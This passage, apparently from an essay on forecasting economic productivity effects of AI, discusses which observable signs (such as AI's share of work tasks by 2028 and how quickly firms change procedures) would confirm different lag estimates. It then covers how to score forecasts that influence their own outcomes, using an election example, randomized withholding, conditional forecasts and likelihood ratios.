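Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which observable events would make them revise their assumptions. Their examples concern what AI systems can do, such as completing several-week software projects without help. For the productivity lag, how firms work is a better sign.

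One measure is the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, which was 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. When American manufacturing productivity took off in 1919, electricity supplied just over half of factory power. If AI also has to reach about half of tasks before productivity takes off, and its share grows by the same percentage every year until then, each forecast implies a different share for the end of 2028.

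| Forecast lag | Productivity takes off | Yearly growth in AI's share of tasks | Share at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (no adjustment) | 2052 | 8% | 7.3% |
| 36 years (cautious inputs) | 2048 | 10% | 7.6% |
| 21 years (optimistic inputs) | 2033 | 31% | 12.9% |

A share well above 10 percent would favour the short lag, and one near 7 or 8 percent would favour the longer ones. No survey is precise enough to distinguish 7.3 percent from 7.6, so this measure can't show whether a small adjustment was better than none. The comparison with factory power is also loose, and technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. If growth is fast at first and then slows, the 2028 figure could seem to support the short lag even if that lag is wrong.

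Fast growth could also come from cheaper or better AI, so a more direct sign is how soon firms change their procedures after buying an AI system. If managers who know the history take just as long as similar managers who don't, *r* is close to zero and the forecaster should drop the adjustment. If the managers who know the history take longer because they are waiting for rivals to go first, *p* should be higher.

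The forecaster should set a date for checking these signs and say beforehand how much each result would change the forecast. Otherwise a supporter of the short lag can explain a disappointing 2028 as a temporary dip before the expected rise, and a sceptic can dismiss a good year as part of the business cycle.

### Scoring a forecast that may have changed the outcome

Forecasters normally compare the forecast with what happened. Kopec gives an example in which this comparison would be misleading. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. An analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Before the broadcast, Jones could win only if all ten coins favored Jones, a chance of about one in 1,000. Afterwards, Jones could lose only if all ten favored Smith.

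If the analyst had announced a 99 percent chance of a Jones victory, the usual score would almost certainly be excellent. The analyst would deserve that score if the forecast had allowed for the broadcast's effect on voters. But if the forecast came from misreading the polls, the score would overstate how well the analyst would do when nobody was listening.

To tell these cases apart, forecasters can record two numbers before publishing, one for what they expect if nobody reacts to the forecast and one for what they expect once people have reacted. Anyone can score the second against the outcome, but scoring the first requires a group of people who never saw the forecast.

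For forecasts about individual firms, researchers could create a group that isn't sent the forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects firms to use AI for 20 percent of their tasks next year if they don't see the forecast, and 24 percent if they do. Researchers send it to a random half of 400 firms. If the firms that didn't receive it reach 19 percent and the others reach 20, the forecaster was nearly right about what would happen without a reaction, but expected a reaction of four percentage points when the measured difference was only one. The true reaction could be somewhat larger, since some firms that weren't sent the forecast may have heard about it from others.

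A forecaster can't make such a comparison for the date of a national productivity surge, but can still make conditional forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for AI timelines more generally. For example, the forecaster could give one date if governments pay for large retraining programmes and another if they don't. Only the forecast whose condition came true can be scored, but the forecaster can no longer blame a missed date on a change of policy.

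Accuracy alone can't show whether learning caused an early surge. Kopec's likelihood ratio can help if the forecaster writes down the probabilities in advance. Suppose they give a surge before 2035 a 60 percent chance if knowledge of history has a strong effect, and 15 percent if it has little. An early surge would then be four times as likely under the first assumption, so seeing one would be fairly good evidence for that assumption. But if AI systems become so cheap and easy to install that an early surge is likely either way, the probabilities might be 80 and 60 percent. The ratio would fall to about 1.3, and the surge would be very weak evidence of what managers had learned.
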